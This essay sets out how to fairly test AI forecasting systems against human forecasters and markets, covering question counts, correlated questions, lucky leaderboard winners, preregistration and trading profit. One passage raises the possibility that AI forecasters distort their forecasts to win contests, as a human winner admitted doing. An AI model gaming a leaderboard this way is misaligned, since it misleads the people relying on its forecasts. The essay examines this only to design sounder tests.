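A fair comparison of AI and human forecasters uses the same questions and dates for both, and gives them the same access to news and prices. It should also match individuals with individuals, or groups with groups. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' announcement objected that ForecastBench compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is typically more accurate than that of any one member.

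An AI system that averages several runs or models is also a crowd, but averaging ten models may help less than averaging ten people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the human range comes from other research and any two forecasters' errors on a yes-or-no question are measured against the same outcome, which tends to correlate them. For example, two people who both answer about 50% to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Measuring people and models on the same questions would show how much of the difference is real.

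Good Judgment proposes an ongoing contest between AI systems and teams of human forecasters, with updated forecasts and questions nominated by decision-makers. It wants teams because, in randomised trials it cites, they outperformed individuals. This would be the right comparison for a client choosing between a forecasting service and an AI system, but someone choosing between one expert and one model needs a comparison with individual forecasters. If the humans may update their forecasts, the AI systems must be able to as well, and the organisers should compare scores for forecasts made at the same times.

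A test should also apply any statistical adjustment to both the AI and human forecasts. Alur and colleagues pushed the superforecasters' probabilities towards 0 or 1 by the amount that most improved their score, and the AIA Forecaster still scored slightly better.

The test needs to describe the AI systems equally exactly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses a Metaculus chart that showed AI still far behind the Pros in May 2026. The chart covered only plain models such as GPT and Claude, and left out systems built for forecasting.

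### How many questions

The number of questions a test needs depends on the smallest edge it should detect and on how much the edge varies between questions. Dominus gives a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' edge of 0.0173 on 57 questions, which allows a rough estimate of that variation. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.0338/3.92, or 0.0086. Multiplying by √57 gives a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question.

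To have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge e at the usual 5% significance level, a test with standard deviation s needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/e)²

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an edge of 0.005,

n = (2.8 × 0.065/0.005)² ≈ 1,300.

Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 330 questions, and detecting one of 0.02 takes about 80. Even if the superforecasters' true edge is exactly 0.0173, a repeat with 57 questions would have only about an even chance of a significant result.

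Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an edge of 0.005 needs 5,567 questions, mainly because they assume forecasts further from the price. With f for the forecast, c for the price and o for the outcome, the edge on one question is

(c − o)² − (f − o)² = c² − f² + 2(f − c)o.

Only the outcome o is uncertain, so if the event's true probability is q, the standard deviation is 2|f − c|√(q(1 − q)). Assuming even odds and a gap of 15 percentage points between f and c, this is 0.15, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. A tester can estimate the standard deviation for a particular system before any question resolves, by using the market price in place of q.

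The standard error in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula grows as a system disagrees more with the market, although they write at one point that it shrinks. Greater disagreement makes skill easier to detect only if the system is right, because its edge then grows faster than the noise. They suggest scoring only the questions on which a system clearly disagrees with the price. This would raise the average edge but add little statistical power, since a forecast equal to the price contributes neither edge nor noise.

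A few hundred questions can be too few to show that a forecaster is better than the market. In one simulation, three artificial forecasters that used the events' true probabilities beat the simulated market by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 questions, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

For comparing two AI systems, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question. Hard questions raise both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

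### Questions that share a cause

The 1,300 questions have to be independent, and real questions often aren't. Whether the harbour reopens in June also affects the port operator's revenue, the number of containers it handles and the price of shipping to the region. A system that is too optimistic about the repairs will probably get questions about all of these wrong, so ten related questions provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

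*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect. If questions come in groups of average size m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of only 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 2,500 instead of 1,300. With groups of 25, it needs 3.4 times as many, or about 4,400. The relevant correlation is between the system's edges on the questions, not between the outcomes. For example, a system that copies the price has no edge on any question, even if the events are closely linked.

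Statistical methods can widen the error bars to allow for groups of questions that share a cause, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the adjusted standard errors are still too small when there are few groups. Analysis can't fix this problem in a test with 1,000 questions about three elections, so the plan should set a minimum number of separate causes.

This is also a reason to treat the superforecasters' interval with caution. Dominus calculated it by resampling individual questions, which treats them as independent. But the superforecasters made all 57 forecasts in July 2024, less than four months before a US presidential election that could have affected the outcomes of several questions.

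### Lucky winners

Shared causes also help forecasters who gamble reach the top of a leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a test has a probability of two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says two thirds expects 0.22 if the toss goes one way and 0.33 if it goes the other, or 0.28 on average. For a gambler who always says one third, the two scores are reversed. With enough questions, one of the two gamblers almost certainly beats the honest forecaster, although both do worse on average.

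Forecasting contests can reward distorted forecasts even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five questions with prizes for the top three places. A perfect forecaster with 30 opponents finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, only slightly more than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These are the best results from many distortions they tried, so luck probably makes them slightly too high. The benefit of distorting a single question was much smaller in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

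Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning. They consider it unclear whether current AI systems do the same, but a leaderboard can have this effect without any intent, because if enough systems enter, some will happen to lean the right way on whatever mattered that season.

Luck is hard to tell from skill. Before correcting for multiple tests, Dominus found two entries on ForecastBench that beat the crowd price. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the price.

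Publishing the analysis plan before the results exist (preregistration) limits how much luck can influence the conclusion. The plan should specify the system, the main comparison, the number of questions and the treatment of missing forecasts. An organiser who doesn't know which system to name can use one round to pick the most promising entry and a new round to measure it, because the first score partly reflects the luck that got the entry picked.

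Running the test in several periods also helps identify systems that gamble. A system that bets everything on one side of an even-odds event has a one in two chance of an excellent score in one period, but only a one in eight chance of excellent scores in three. Paleka and colleagues point out that the forecast dates have to move as well as the resolution dates, so that the outcome of any given election is still uncertain in only one period.

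Testing over several periods can also confirm a difference that one period's results are too uncertain to establish. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots scored −8.9 against Metaculus's Pros in the last quarter of 2024, with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1. That result alone is compatible with a tie, but the Pros led in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and by a significant margin in the other three.

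If a test compares many systems, the correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison, including those nobody intends to publish. Ten systems give 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all ten systems were equally good. The software in *evalci* (2026) runs all the pairs and adjusts the results together, which prevents users from testing every pair but correcting only for the ones they favour.

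### Trading profit as a test

Paleka and colleagues say that developers should ideally test a final system by trying to make money on live prediction markets. Copying the market price earns nothing, so the system has to find errors that other people with money at stake have missed.

Profit measures something different from accuracy, however. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, the event's true probability is 70%, and a system's forecast is 95%. Buying the contract, as the forecast recommends, earns an average of 10 cents before trading costs because the price is too low. Yet the system's expected Brier score is 0.0525 worse than the market's, because its forecast is 25 percentage points from the true probability and the market's is only 10. A company that planned its operations around the 95% forecast would be worse off than if it had used the market price.

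Trading costs can also hide real skill. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, so a trader who buys at 50 cents may be able to sell at only 48. If a system knows the true probability, an edge of 0.005 corresponds to a price that is wrong by about 7 cents. Paying half the gap to enter the trade would take 14% to 35% of the expected profit, before fees, and selling early would mean paying the other half too.

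Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last month of that period and lost an average of only 1.1%, but that average includes one model that made no trades. The models could also choose among all of Polymarket's questions, whereas on Kalshi they had a fixed list. The difference in losses between the two exchanges is therefore weak evidence about forecasting ability.

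Profit on Polymarket didn't follow the share of bets won either. An early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but had a return of -1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and had a return of -0.09%. The prices paid and the sizes of the bets explain the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to profit as a benchmark because it mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk.

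The Kalshi ranking was also unstable. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro lost the most in the first 34 days, but the account values imply that they lost the least in the remaining 23 days (about 5% and 7%). Grok 4.20 led in the first phase but lost about 16% in the second. The final standings don't show this reversal because they include the earlier losses.

Simulated trading avoids the risk but makes a trader's results look better than they would be with real money. The exchanges often rejected the models' real orders because nobody would trade at the requested price, whereas simulated orders always went through. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the six models that traded real money with four newer ones that traded simulated money for three days, including one that gained 6%.

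Even real profits may not increase with the amount bet. In a thinly traded market, a price can stay wrong because traders would earn only a few dollars by correcting it, and a larger order would move the price against the buyer. A trading test should therefore report how much money the system could have bet at the quoted prices, and record its probabilities so they can be scored separately.
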